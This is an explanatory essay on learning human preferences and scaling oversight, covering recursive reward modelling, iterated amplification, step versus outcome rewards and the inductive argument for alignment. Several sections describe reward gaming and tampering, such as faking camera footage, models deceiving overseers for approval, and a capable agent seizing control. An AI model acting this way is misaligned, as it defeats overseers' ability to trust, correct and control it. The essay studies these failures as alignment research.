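Behaviour never completely determines a reward function. Doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. A constant reward function causes more trouble. It makes every action equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with it and no single experiment can rule it out, as Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Watching the person in other settings often helps. A man who passes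 a bakery on his way to work may want bread or may just be taking the shortest route. If the bakery moves, his new route will help show which.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that may remain however many new settings a person is observed in. They represent the person by a reward function R and a planner p, where p is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases and mistakes. Her policy is π = p(R). An observer who knows π exactly still has to work out which p and R produced it.

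Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A rational person with reward function R behaves exactly like an anti-rational person with reward function −R, who always does the opposite of what would serve her. For example, a man who hates bread but is perfectly bad at avoiding it will follow a bakery wherever it moves, just as a rational man who loves bread would.

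Any reward function fits a person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. The person might even want nothing and simply act as he does. An agent that tries to serve him can therefore go badly wrong. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best it could have achieved for him. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits his behaviour.

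Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, does not help to infer what a person wants from her behaviour. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The explanation that the person wants nothing is among the simplest, because it needs only a description of her behaviour, which any other explanation must also account for.

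A sensible explanation probably needs a longer description. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their case with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. Their formal results also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the right explanation the shortest description. Nobody has a principled way to pick such a language without already knowing the right explanation.

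They conclude that a program needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. Working methods already contain some. The comparison formula includes the assumption that people choose the better clip more often than not, which excludes the anti-rational judge. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers inferred what players believed about their own serves by assuming that the players wanted to win.

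Newer methods still rely on such assumptions or aim for less. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators to narrow down the possible reward functions. Their guarantees can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but someone has to specify in advance how far each falls short. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives up on finding the exact reward function and looks for one that leads to approximately the same behaviour. Even that can be impossible if the program has observed only one fixed pair of policies.

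### When data on human behaviour is unlimited

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion informally. He imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The program must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes all the practical difficulties of collecting and processing data, but he considers it wide open.

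An accurate model of human behaviour is not enough to improve on it, because a perfectly accurate model of a chess player makes all her blunders. To play better than she does, an agent has to know which of her moves were mistakes. The model of human error is therefore "the main affair", in Christiano's words. Accuracy does not help in building this model, because the record of human behaviour contains both mistakes and good decisions without marking which are which. In chess, the rules define winning and so help to separate them, but when a city council builds a motorway through the old town, an observer cannot tell from the decision alone whether the council misjudged the traffic or cared little about the old town.

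Existing methods mostly treat human error as random noise around good choices. Christiano thinks this can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that any principled account of what the brain optimises would arrive at something like reproductive success, which is not the objective anyone is looking for. One reader suggested that an agent unsure of a person's preferences could protect her ability to act for herself, even if this satisfied fewer of her preferences. That would limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the agent would still need to learn what protecting this ability involves.

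### Long-term values and near-term goals

The difficulty depends on how much the agent has to infer. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which Christiano first posted in 2015, describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner infers what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after her death. It might spend years on projects she would never have chosen herself. A narrow learner infers what she is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without causing new ones. It corrects only errors she would recognise as errors.

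The comparison experiments are at the narrow end, since people can recognise a backflip without deciding what makes a life good. An ambitious learner has to settle questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. A narrow learner can avoid many of these questions, but it seems too limited to help people who want plans far better than their own.

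Christiano thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears to. People's near-term goals include staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and coming to understand what they want, and an agent could pursue all of these in very inventive ways. It could also help people reason about their long-term values with fewer errors. The agent would need a robust concept of control, but it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed. He expected narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but admitted that the connection was not well understood.

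### Two assumptions

People infer each other's intentions all the time. Someone who sees a colleague pushing at a door marked "pull" doesn't conclude that he wants it to stay shut. If most people can do this, a machine might learn it from enough examples. Leike and colleagues use this intuition to support the first of the two assumptions behind their proposal:

1. A program can learn what users intend with sufficiently high accuracy.
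2. For many of the tasks that people want done, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour.

They also support the first assumption by pointing out that machine learning systems can already learn concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge what others want and how rational they are, and that these judgments often agree. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation. For example, an observer assumes that people who push at doors usually want to go through them.

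Leike and his co-authors can accept the theorem, because it rules out only learning intentions from behaviour alone. A program that also learns from people's explanations, corrections and comparisons can pick up their shared assumptions, provided its designers have it treat those statements as mostly sincere and right. This should work best where people agree, and less well for an economic policy or a transit system, where even experts may disagree about which decisions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

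The second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. However, Leike and his co-authors expect it to hold if the agent has to explain its answer.

They also give a short argument that a correct reward function exists. A history is a complete record of what an agent has observed and done. H is the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, one can define a function that rewards the agent every few steps only if its history belongs to H. An agent that maximises this reward will behave as intended.

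So a reward function can in principle express what the user wants. The argument gives no practical way to find that function, because computing it would require recognising intended behaviour in every possible case. Leike and his co-authors acknowledge that a reward model may be too small to represent the function, may need more feedback than people can provide, or may give the wrong scores in unfamiliar situations. Even with the correct reward function, an agent may behave badly, for example because it explores too little to discover what the function rewards most.

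### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, a user first trains agent A₁ on a task that she can judge alone. A₁ then helps her judge the outcomes of a harder task, and she uses those judgments to train A₂. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps her judge agent Aₖ.

Leike and his co-authors illustrate this with an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Without help, the user would have to read an entire book each time she gave feedback. With help, the training could go as follows:

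1. The user trains assistants to summarise a plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. She can judge this work herself, for instance on stories she has already read.
2. The novel-writing agent produces a book, and the assistants report on it.
3. The user reads the reports and judges the book. Her judgment trains the novelist's reward model.
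4. The novelist trains on the reward model's scores and writes new books, which the assistants and the user evaluate in turn.

Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the novelist's. Most educated people could summarise a plot or check grammar, and each report covers one aspect of the book and is far shorter than the book itself. As the chain of agents grows, the user leaves more of the detailed evaluation to agents she trusts. Leike and his co-authors compare this to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams.

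The user also has to decide which aspects to evaluate. If no assistant checks whether the plot comes from an existing book, an original novel and a copied one will get the same reward when they are otherwise equally good, so training doesn't encourage originality. It may even discourage originality, if copying a famous plot is an easy way to get good reports on the story and characters. Leike and his co-authors warn that an agent might optimise a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. That direction depends on what raises the scores for the other aspects, and the user has no reason to expect it to be the one she wants.

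Leike and his co-authors suggest having one agent propose the list of aspects and another look for omissions. The user could also revise the list after seeing later results, such as what readers think of the book. But the second agent will catch only the omissions it can recognise, and the results may arrive late. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in training the next.

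### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent gets more reward than intended by exploiting a loophole in the process that determines the reward. Leike and his co-authors distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering.

In reward gaming, an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent got a high score by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. The scoring worked as programmed, but the score was a poor measure of racing. A learned reward model can contain similar mistakes. In Atari experiments where the reward model stopped receiving feedback, the agent's predicted score rose while its true score fell sharply.

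Gaming can be hard to tell apart from creativity. Both the CoastRunners agent and AlphaGo, with move 37, found high-scoring behaviour that people hadn't expected, and only someone who knows what the task is for can see that the CoastRunners agent went wrong. A user who keeps giving feedback during training can mark the circling boat down as soon as she notices the loophole, provided it is visible to her. Leike and his co-authors think gaming may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

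Reward tampering interferes with the process that produces the reward. An agent might alter the user's feedback, the observations that reach the reward model, the reward model's code or the memory that stores the reward. The video game Super Mario World, for example, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions that lead to good-looking results. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening.

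A more accurate reward model can prevent gaming, but preventing tampering may also require more secure software, hardware and feedback. Leike and his co-authors suggest that an agent could plan by scoring possible futures with its current reward model. It would then gain nothing by rewriting the reward model, because the current version would still score the futures in which it did so. But the agent could still gain by tampering with cameras if the current reward model scores futures only from their footage.

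## What separates the two routes, and how they are combined

When Leike's group at DeepMind developed recursive reward modelling, they thought it was quite different from capability amplification, which they took to mean training a model to reason as an expert does. Christiano considered their proposal a form of iterated amplification, although he understood that they had developed it mostly independently.

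The disagreement was largely about the name. Christiano uses "iterated amplification" for any procedure that alternates amplification and distillation, even if the new agent doesn't copy the amplified one. Recursive reward modelling fits this definition because a person with trained assistants is the amplified system, and a new agent learns from her judgments. Leike and colleagues accept this in their paper and describe their proposal as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. They treat their original understanding of amplification as a separate approach, "imitating expert reasoning".

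Their example is estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert could ask for the country's population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers. A model that imitates her learns to ask the same subquestions and combine the answers as she does. Under recursive reward modelling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method. The user judges the result, perhaps with one assistant checking the population figure and another comparing the estimate with import records.

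### What the helpers do and how the new agent learns

The two treatments of the pineapple question differ in how they use helpers and in how the new agent learns. Helpers can supply parts of an answer or help a person judge another agent's answer. The new agent can learn by copying or by maximising a score that represents the overseer's approval. Either use of helpers can be combined with either way of learning.

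Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, calls the two uses of helpers task-based and reward-based. In a task-based approach, an agent learns to perform a task or to reason in a particular way, while in a reward-based approach it learns to provide a good reward signal for another system. He classes iterated amplification, in its original form, as task-based and recursive reward modelling as reward-based. He finds task-based systems more elegant when everything works, but expects reward-based ones to work better given the messiness of real training.

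In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguishes versions of amplification by how the model M learns. He writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with M's help. In imitative amplification, M learns to reproduce Amp(M)'s answers, as in the 2018 experiments. In approval-based amplification, M produces an answer, the person uses M to help her judge it, and M learns to maximise her approval. Recursive reward modelling also trains M on her judgments, but through a learned reward model.

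Combining the two distinctions gives four cells:

| | The new agent copies | The new agent maximises a score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers supply parts of the answer (task-based) | Imitative amplification | A divided task with a reward for each part |
| Helpers judge the answer (reward-based) | Copying the answers that the overseer selects | Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling |

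Suppose the task is to summarise a long novel. In imitative amplification, copies of the current model each summarise a chapter, a person uses those summaries to write a summary of the book, and the new model learns to imitate hers. If the task is divided and each part earns a reward, the copies still summarise the chapters, but the new model writes the book summary. The person rates it against the chapter summaries, and the model trains to get higher ratings.

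In the reward-based versions, the new model writes the whole summary and the helpers look for faults in it, such as a missing character or an invented death. If the new model learns by copying, it writes several summaries and trains to reproduce the one the person selects. In approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling, it trains to raise its score instead, and may learn to write a kind of summary that nobody showed it.

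Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling are in the same cell, but differ in how far ahead the agent has to look. Approval applies to a single answer or action, and the agent has no reason to sacrifice approval now for more later. A reward model can score the result of a long sequence of actions. If the summariser spends hours taking notes, an overseer who gives approval has to judge whether each note is worth taking. With a reward model, she can judge the finished summary, and the agent can learn which notes helped through reinforcement learning. Leike and his co-authors object to rewarding individual actions because it returns the burden of credit assignment to the user and limits the agent's ingenuity.

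The distinction between copying and maximising can also disappear. Hubinger considers an overseer who works out her own answer before seeing the model's, then bases her approval on how close the two are. The model maximises her approval by copying her, and repeated rounds lead to HCH, the same limit as imitative amplification. Under ordinary approval, the limit is a hierarchy in which people alternate with models that maximise their approval. Such a hierarchy's behaviour is harder to predict, and its models might gain approval by deceiving people.

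### Summarising whole books

Three years after the two proposals appeared, an OpenAI team managed by Christiano and Leike combined them in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The team used models from the GPT-3 family, which could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while the training books, mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words.

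A simple program cut each book into sections short enough for the model, which summarised them one by one. The program then joined several summaries together for the model to summarise, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. Each summary was between a fifth and a tenth as long as the text it covered. The program also gave the model the summaries of earlier passages to help it follow the story.

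People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model and improve the summariser by reinforcement learning. People judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the lowest. Each summary earned a separate reward, and a good summary of the whole book did not increase the reward for the section summaries beneath it.

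Because the task was divided into parts, nobody had to read a whole book to supply training data. Wu and colleagues estimated that each item of data would otherwise have cost more than 50 times as much. The model used the lower-level summaries to write, and people used them to judge what it wrote. The researchers therefore describe the method as a specific version of iterated amplification, and also as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries count as an aid to evaluation.

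They tested the results on the 40 most popular books of 2020, according to Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores. On average, however, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They contained many of the important events but often read like a list.

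Some mistakes came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about mystery novels, where a detail may matter only much later, and about a slow build-up of love or resentment. If each sign of resentment is too minor for a chapter summary, the book summary will leave the resentment out, even though a reader would consider it a main theme. People who judged the final summary against the chapter summaries could not have noticed the omission.

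Training at the higher levels also added little. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 sections of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on every level. Errors in lower summaries carried upward, and each round of training changed the summaries the next level worked from. Training the lowest level further often improved results at the second level.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" left out one part of iterated amplification. It did not train a single model to go directly from a book to its summary, which would have required a model able to read a whole book. The study is good evidence that people can supervise a long task in pieces, at least where a simple program can divide it. It did not test whether a fast model can learn to do the whole task itself and then help with a harder one.

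### Trust and cost

Leike and his co-authors expected a system that imitates expert reasoning to be easier to interpret, and so easier to trust, than one trained by recursive reward modelling. If the expert's reasoning is aligned with the user, one can hope the model stays aligned when it improves on the expert by running faster or in many copies. They still preferred recursive reward modelling, their own proposal, because imitation might not be economically competitive. Developers may not choose the safer method if it costs much more or gives a weaker product.

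One drawback of learning from demonstrations is that a person needs expertise to demonstrate a task, but often not to judge the result. Demonstrations may also leave out the thinking that mattered. A scientist who solves a problem by noticing an analogy with a different field may write down every step of the solution without showing how she noticed the analogy. Imitation also rarely surpasses its source, but this matters less in amplification, where the source is a person with many helpers.

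How much easier it is to judge work than to produce it depends on the task. In an example that Leike and his co-authors take from the theory of computation, the task is to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. A choice between two economic policies has no such check, so imitating a good economist may take no more effort than judging her work.

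Hubinger divides competitiveness into the cost of training a system and the quality of what it can do once trained. He thinks imitation of human language could be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. A model may learn more efficiently from approval than from imitation, though he points out that a powerful language model could also give detailed feedback on how far an answer differs from the overseer's.

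Imitative amplification will fall short in quality if some problems need a flash of insight that no arrangement of people can reproduce. Models that maximise approval might produce ideas that no person would have had, but they might also produce ideas that only sound good. If the faults in those ideas take years to appear, the method will look better than it is.

The book study directly compares the human effort needed for copying and for learning from comparisons. On the lowest-level task, Wu and colleagues trained a model to copy 10,000 human-written summaries and then trained it with 10,000 comparisons. It did significantly better than a model that copied 20,000 summaries. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well. Each comparison also took people a third as long as writing a summary. This supports Leike's position, at least for summaries of short passages, but the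 better method still began with copying. Reinforcement learning helped once the model was good enough for comparisons to be informative.

### Rewarding steps or results

A person who divides a task can see the intermediate work and could reward each step. In reward learning as Leike and his co-authors describe it, she only has to judge the outcome. Researchers call the first process supervision and the second outcome supervision, and have compared them mainly on mathematics, where models write out their reasoning before they answer.

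*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the distinction between process and outcome feedback is separate from the one between copying and maximising. Reinforcement learning can reward individual steps, and a model that copies solutions may be learning from outcomes if someone selected those solutions only because they ended in the right answer.

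Working at DeepMind, they trained a language model on school mathematics problems. For the process-based reward model, annotators found the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The researchers then measured how often a model gave the wrong answer and, among its right answers, how often the reasoning contained a mistake:

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
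|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Copying, then a reward model trained on results | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Every method produced 96 solutions to each problem. In the upper two rows, the final answer was the most common one, while in the lower two a reward model also helped choose it. Rewarding final answers was about as good as copying whole solutions for getting the answer right, and it required people to write far less, but it left more bad reasoning. For example, one problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct answer of 12.

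The figures for faulty reasoning are rough. The 19.8 per cent in the table could be as low as 7.9 if both raters had to object to a step, or as high as 31.7 if one objection was enough.

A reward model trained only on final answers did as well as one trained on individual steps. Its predictions matched people's labels for each step 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other domains. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but a model that manipulates a user may still get a high satisfaction rating.

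In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback. People supplied about 800,000 labels for individual steps. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, the solution scores about 82 per cent. If one step has only a 10 per cent chance and the other nine stay at 98, the score drops to about 8 per cent.

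The researchers used this score to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the chosen solution was right for 78.2 per cent of the test problems. A reward model trained on results did worse, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. On science and mathematics exams too recent for the models to have been trained on, choosing by steps gave the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for choosing by results. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study found no such advantage because it used too few step labels. They also estimated that each label was 2.6 times as useful when labellers concentrated on wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly.

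An alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues consider process supervision inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. It also performed better, so they described its tax as negative. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment did little to test whether a model trained to maximise the reward would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

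### Checking answers by program

Large-scale reinforcement learning applies that pressure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training two reasoning models. For the first, R1-Zero, programs checked mathematical answers against the correct ones and ran code against prepared tests. The model was also rewarded for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but not for the reasoning itself.

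For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training compared each answer's reward rᵢ with those of the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Aᵢ is then about 1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

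R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and its reasoning became much longer. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for these tasks, whether they judged steps or results, because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power. Training with a program that checked final answers succeeded, which undercuts any claim that step labels are necessary for capable reasoning, but this is little evidence about tasks whose answers no program can check.

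Later papers are mostly wary of learned step rewards, as DeepSeek was. *VeriGate* (2026) says these rewards help a model identify which parts of a solution were good, but that relying on them as the main reward is problematic because models exploit their systematic errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable.

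By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists step rewards as harder to exploit than outcome rewards. That may well be right when both rewards come from learned models, as in its comparison, since the model being trained would have to fool the judge at every step. But the comparison doesn't cover programs that check the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the scope for exploitation that such a program had removed. It proposes having programs check the steps too, by testing whether each operation meets a specification, an approach that suits computations better than legal arguments.

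*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports that researchers automated the labelling of steps because human labelling was expensive. One method completes a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it ends correctly. Another asks a language model to judge the step, which has given better labels. The counting method judges a step entirely by outcomes, so its labels no longer depend on a person understanding the reasoning. That human understanding was much of what made step labels attractive for alignment.

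Rewarding only outcomes can also improve a model's ability to check individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a solution is correct and rewards only the prediction. The model gets better at checking steps because careful checking leads to better predictions. This extends what Uesato and colleagues had noticed and depends on the same condition, that bad steps spoil the outcome.

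### What current training takes from each route

R1, the second of DeepSeek's models, combined several of these methods. The company wanted it to write readable prose and handle ordinary requests, which R1-Zero did poorly. Its training had four stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* and an updated survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), give the details:

| Stage | What the model learned from | Related part of the two routes |
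|---|---|---|
| Copying examples | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | Imitation |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Programs that checked answers, format and language | Neither, since a program gave the signal |
| Selecting and copying | The best of the model's own answers and other material, about 800,000 samples in all | Amplification followed by distillation |
| Reinforcement learning on all tasks | Program checks and learned reward models | Reward learning |

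The third stage belongs in the table's cell for copying selected answers. Writing many answers and keeping the best is a simple form of amplification, and training on the ones kept makes good answers more likely at the first attempt. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models by training them on its output, but this was to get cheaper models rather than a stronger helper for another round.

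DeepSeek used reward learning for qualities that no program could judge, such as the helpfulness of a reply. It used the learned helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on preferences risked reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final reply, while the safety model also evaluated the reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language because people found that easier to read, although it slightly lowered performance.

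R1 dates from January 2025, and stronger models have replaced it since, so other companies' methods may differ a good deal. But the 2026 papers still start from results checked by a program and treat learned step rewards as an addition that needs care. DeepSeek's recipe also lacks the most distinctive features of the two proposals: a person who splits a hard question among copies of the model, and assistants who help her examine an answer she could not judge alone.

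R1's training does use one system to train the next. To build the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of replies. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that neither reply benefited from its position. DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. This removes some errors, but if V3 consistently preferred a confident reply to a correct one, its four judgments would agree and the preference would pass into R1's reward.

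## The inductive argument that alignment survives each round

If a preference for confident replies can pass from one model to the next, better motives might pass on in the same way. Christiano's case that iterated amplification can produce aligned agents depends on this and has the form of a proof by induction. To prove by induction that something is true of every whole number, mathematicians prove it for the first number, then prove that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. In Christiano's argument, the numbers count rounds of training.

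### Three premises

Suppose that A₀ is an aligned agent and that Amp(Aₙ), a person with many copies of Aₙ, oversees the training of Aₙ₊₁. In a discussion of Leike's proposal, Christiano gave three premises that together would make every later agent aligned:

1. Amplification preserves alignment, so if Aₙ is aligned, Amp(Aₙ) is too.
2. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the overseer is smart enough relative to the agent in training.
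3. Amplification produces overseers that are smart enough, so Amp(Aₙ) can oversee the training of Aₙ₊₁.

Since A₀ is aligned, the first premise implies that Amp(A₀) is too. The third premise implies that Amp(A₀) is smart enough to oversee A₁, and the second then implies that A₁ is aligned. The same steps show that A₂ is aligned, and so on for every agent in the sequence. If a premise fails in any round, the proof does not cover later agents, although some of them may still be aligned.

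The first step of the induction looks easy to establish, since a weak agent can do little harm. Christiano adds that developers could design the amplification step to work from an arbitrary start, as in the 2018 experiments, where A began by answering at random. One reader objected that the human overseer was herself shaped by her parents, so the induction has no valid first step. The objection has some merit because, if the argument holds, each round preserves whatever the first overseer was trying to do. If she is a fanatic, preserving her aims does not protect anyone else.

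Christiano likes this structure because it splits the problem of training an aligned AI system into two problems, amplification and distillation, that each look easier than the original. He expects at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

AI researchers now discuss the argument as a working plan. In one online exchange, a commenter proposed that each aligned model could help align the next, and cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as evidence that the first step had already succeeded. An Anthropic researcher agreed that this was the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working, but said the company still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

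Leike and colleagues make the same kind of argument for recursive reward modelling. They write that if reward modelling yields aligned agents and there is a bound on how far errors accumulate, one can argue by induction that the whole hierarchy of agents is aligned. They don't establish that such a bound exists.

For imitative amplification, the argument depends mostly on the first premise, because any fault in how the agents combine their work goes straight into the answers that the new agent copies. For recursive reward modelling, it depends more on the second and third premises, because the overseer has to recognise every loophole that the new agent finds in its search for a higher score.

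### What has to stay the same

The inductive argument works only if "aligned" means the same thing in every round. Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem on inferring preferences, doubts that it does, because he thinks alignment can be defined only relative to a level of capability.

In his example, a reward function R matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. A person trains the first agent on R, that agent trains a more capable one on R, and so on. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take control, and its predecessors fully agree to this because they all have the same objective. It then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances and keeps maximising R, which has little to do with human happiness there. This last agent is misaligned because it can do more than its predecessors could, even though the goal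 never changed.

One of Armstrong's readers gives a numerical version. Suppose nobody has taught an AI system to limit its energy use, and each generation uses ten times as much as the one before. If the first uses one watt, nobody will object for several rounds. After ten rounds the system uses 10 gigawatts, and after nineteen it uses 10 billion gigawatts, far more power than the Earth receives from the Sun.

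Armstrong makes the objection more precise in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. Let Tₙ be the tasks that agent Aₙ attempts and Pₙ the policies it can choose among, which is a rough measure of its power. If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, developers might hope for either of two things:

- Aₙ₊₁ is also aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.
- Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁.

Armstrong accepts that some training process can probably produce an agent that is aligned while its options are limited. But iterated amplification needs agents that stay aligned as their options grow, because each new agent can do more than the last. For example, a spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but its good record is little evidence of how it would behave if it controlled the mail server.

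Christiano replies that he means alignment to cover every situation, not only everyday ones, at whatever level of competence the agent has. In Armstrong's example, people could see that maximising R would be worse for them than staying in control. An agent that gives R to its successor has therefore already failed to do what they want, so alignment is lost at that step. The agent can avoid this without knowing what people ultimately value. Christiano says he could try to help an alien get what it wants even if its mind had nothing in common with his.

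Christiano concedes that an agent with good motives might not know how to tell its successor to leave people in control. The agent might also generalise catastrophically to situations unlike those in its training, and Armstrong answered that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considers such failures a general problem of reliable machine learning, because an agent trained on the correct reward function could fail in the same way. He is right, but the inductive argument still depends on solving that problem, since every round produces an agent with options that its predecessor never had.

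In 2018 Christiano confirmed a stronger definition, under which an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and judges a more capable agent in a way that preserves alignment, including that agent's ability to pass alignment on. This property carries over from each agent to the next almost by definition. However, Armstrong finds it much less intuitive than being "nice". It also makes the first round demanding, because the human overseer has to ensure that A₀ will judge its successor well, that the successor will judge the next agent well, and so on for agents that nobody has built.

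Armstrong expects any candidate for the invariant to meet one of four fates:

1. It does not survive the rounds.
2. It survives because it already contains a full account of what people value, in which case nobody needed the induction.
3. It survives but covers too little to make a powerful agent safe.
4. It survives and makes the agent safe, but the work takes only one or two rounds.

He considers the first three more likely than the fourth. One reply was that this list suits agents that each maximise a simple objective, but early agents in the chain might realise that they don't know how best to help. They could ask people and defer to them for many rounds before anyone settled on an objective.

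### Benign and corrigible agents

Christiano originally wanted to show that agents stay benign, meaning that they optimise in accordance with people's preferences. Benignness is hard to use as an invariant because it comes in degrees. An agent that slightly misunderstands those preferences is slightly less benign, and the next agent may be slightly worse again. In June 2017 he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead.

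A corrigible agent, in Christiano's broad sense, helps its overseer to correct it, make better decisions and keep effective control of her resources. It can do this while knowing little about her deeper values. For example, it turns off when she presses the off switch because she wants it to, and predicting this takes little insight. Christiano also thinks it is easier to predict that she will object to a plan that deceives her than to invent the deception.

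Small errors are more likely to be corrected if an agent is corrigible. Agents generally want to build successors that share their preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's values will tend to pass the distortion on. It may also resist correction, because a corrected agent would pursue something else. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even where it has misunderstood them, because it knows she would want the misunderstanding fixed.

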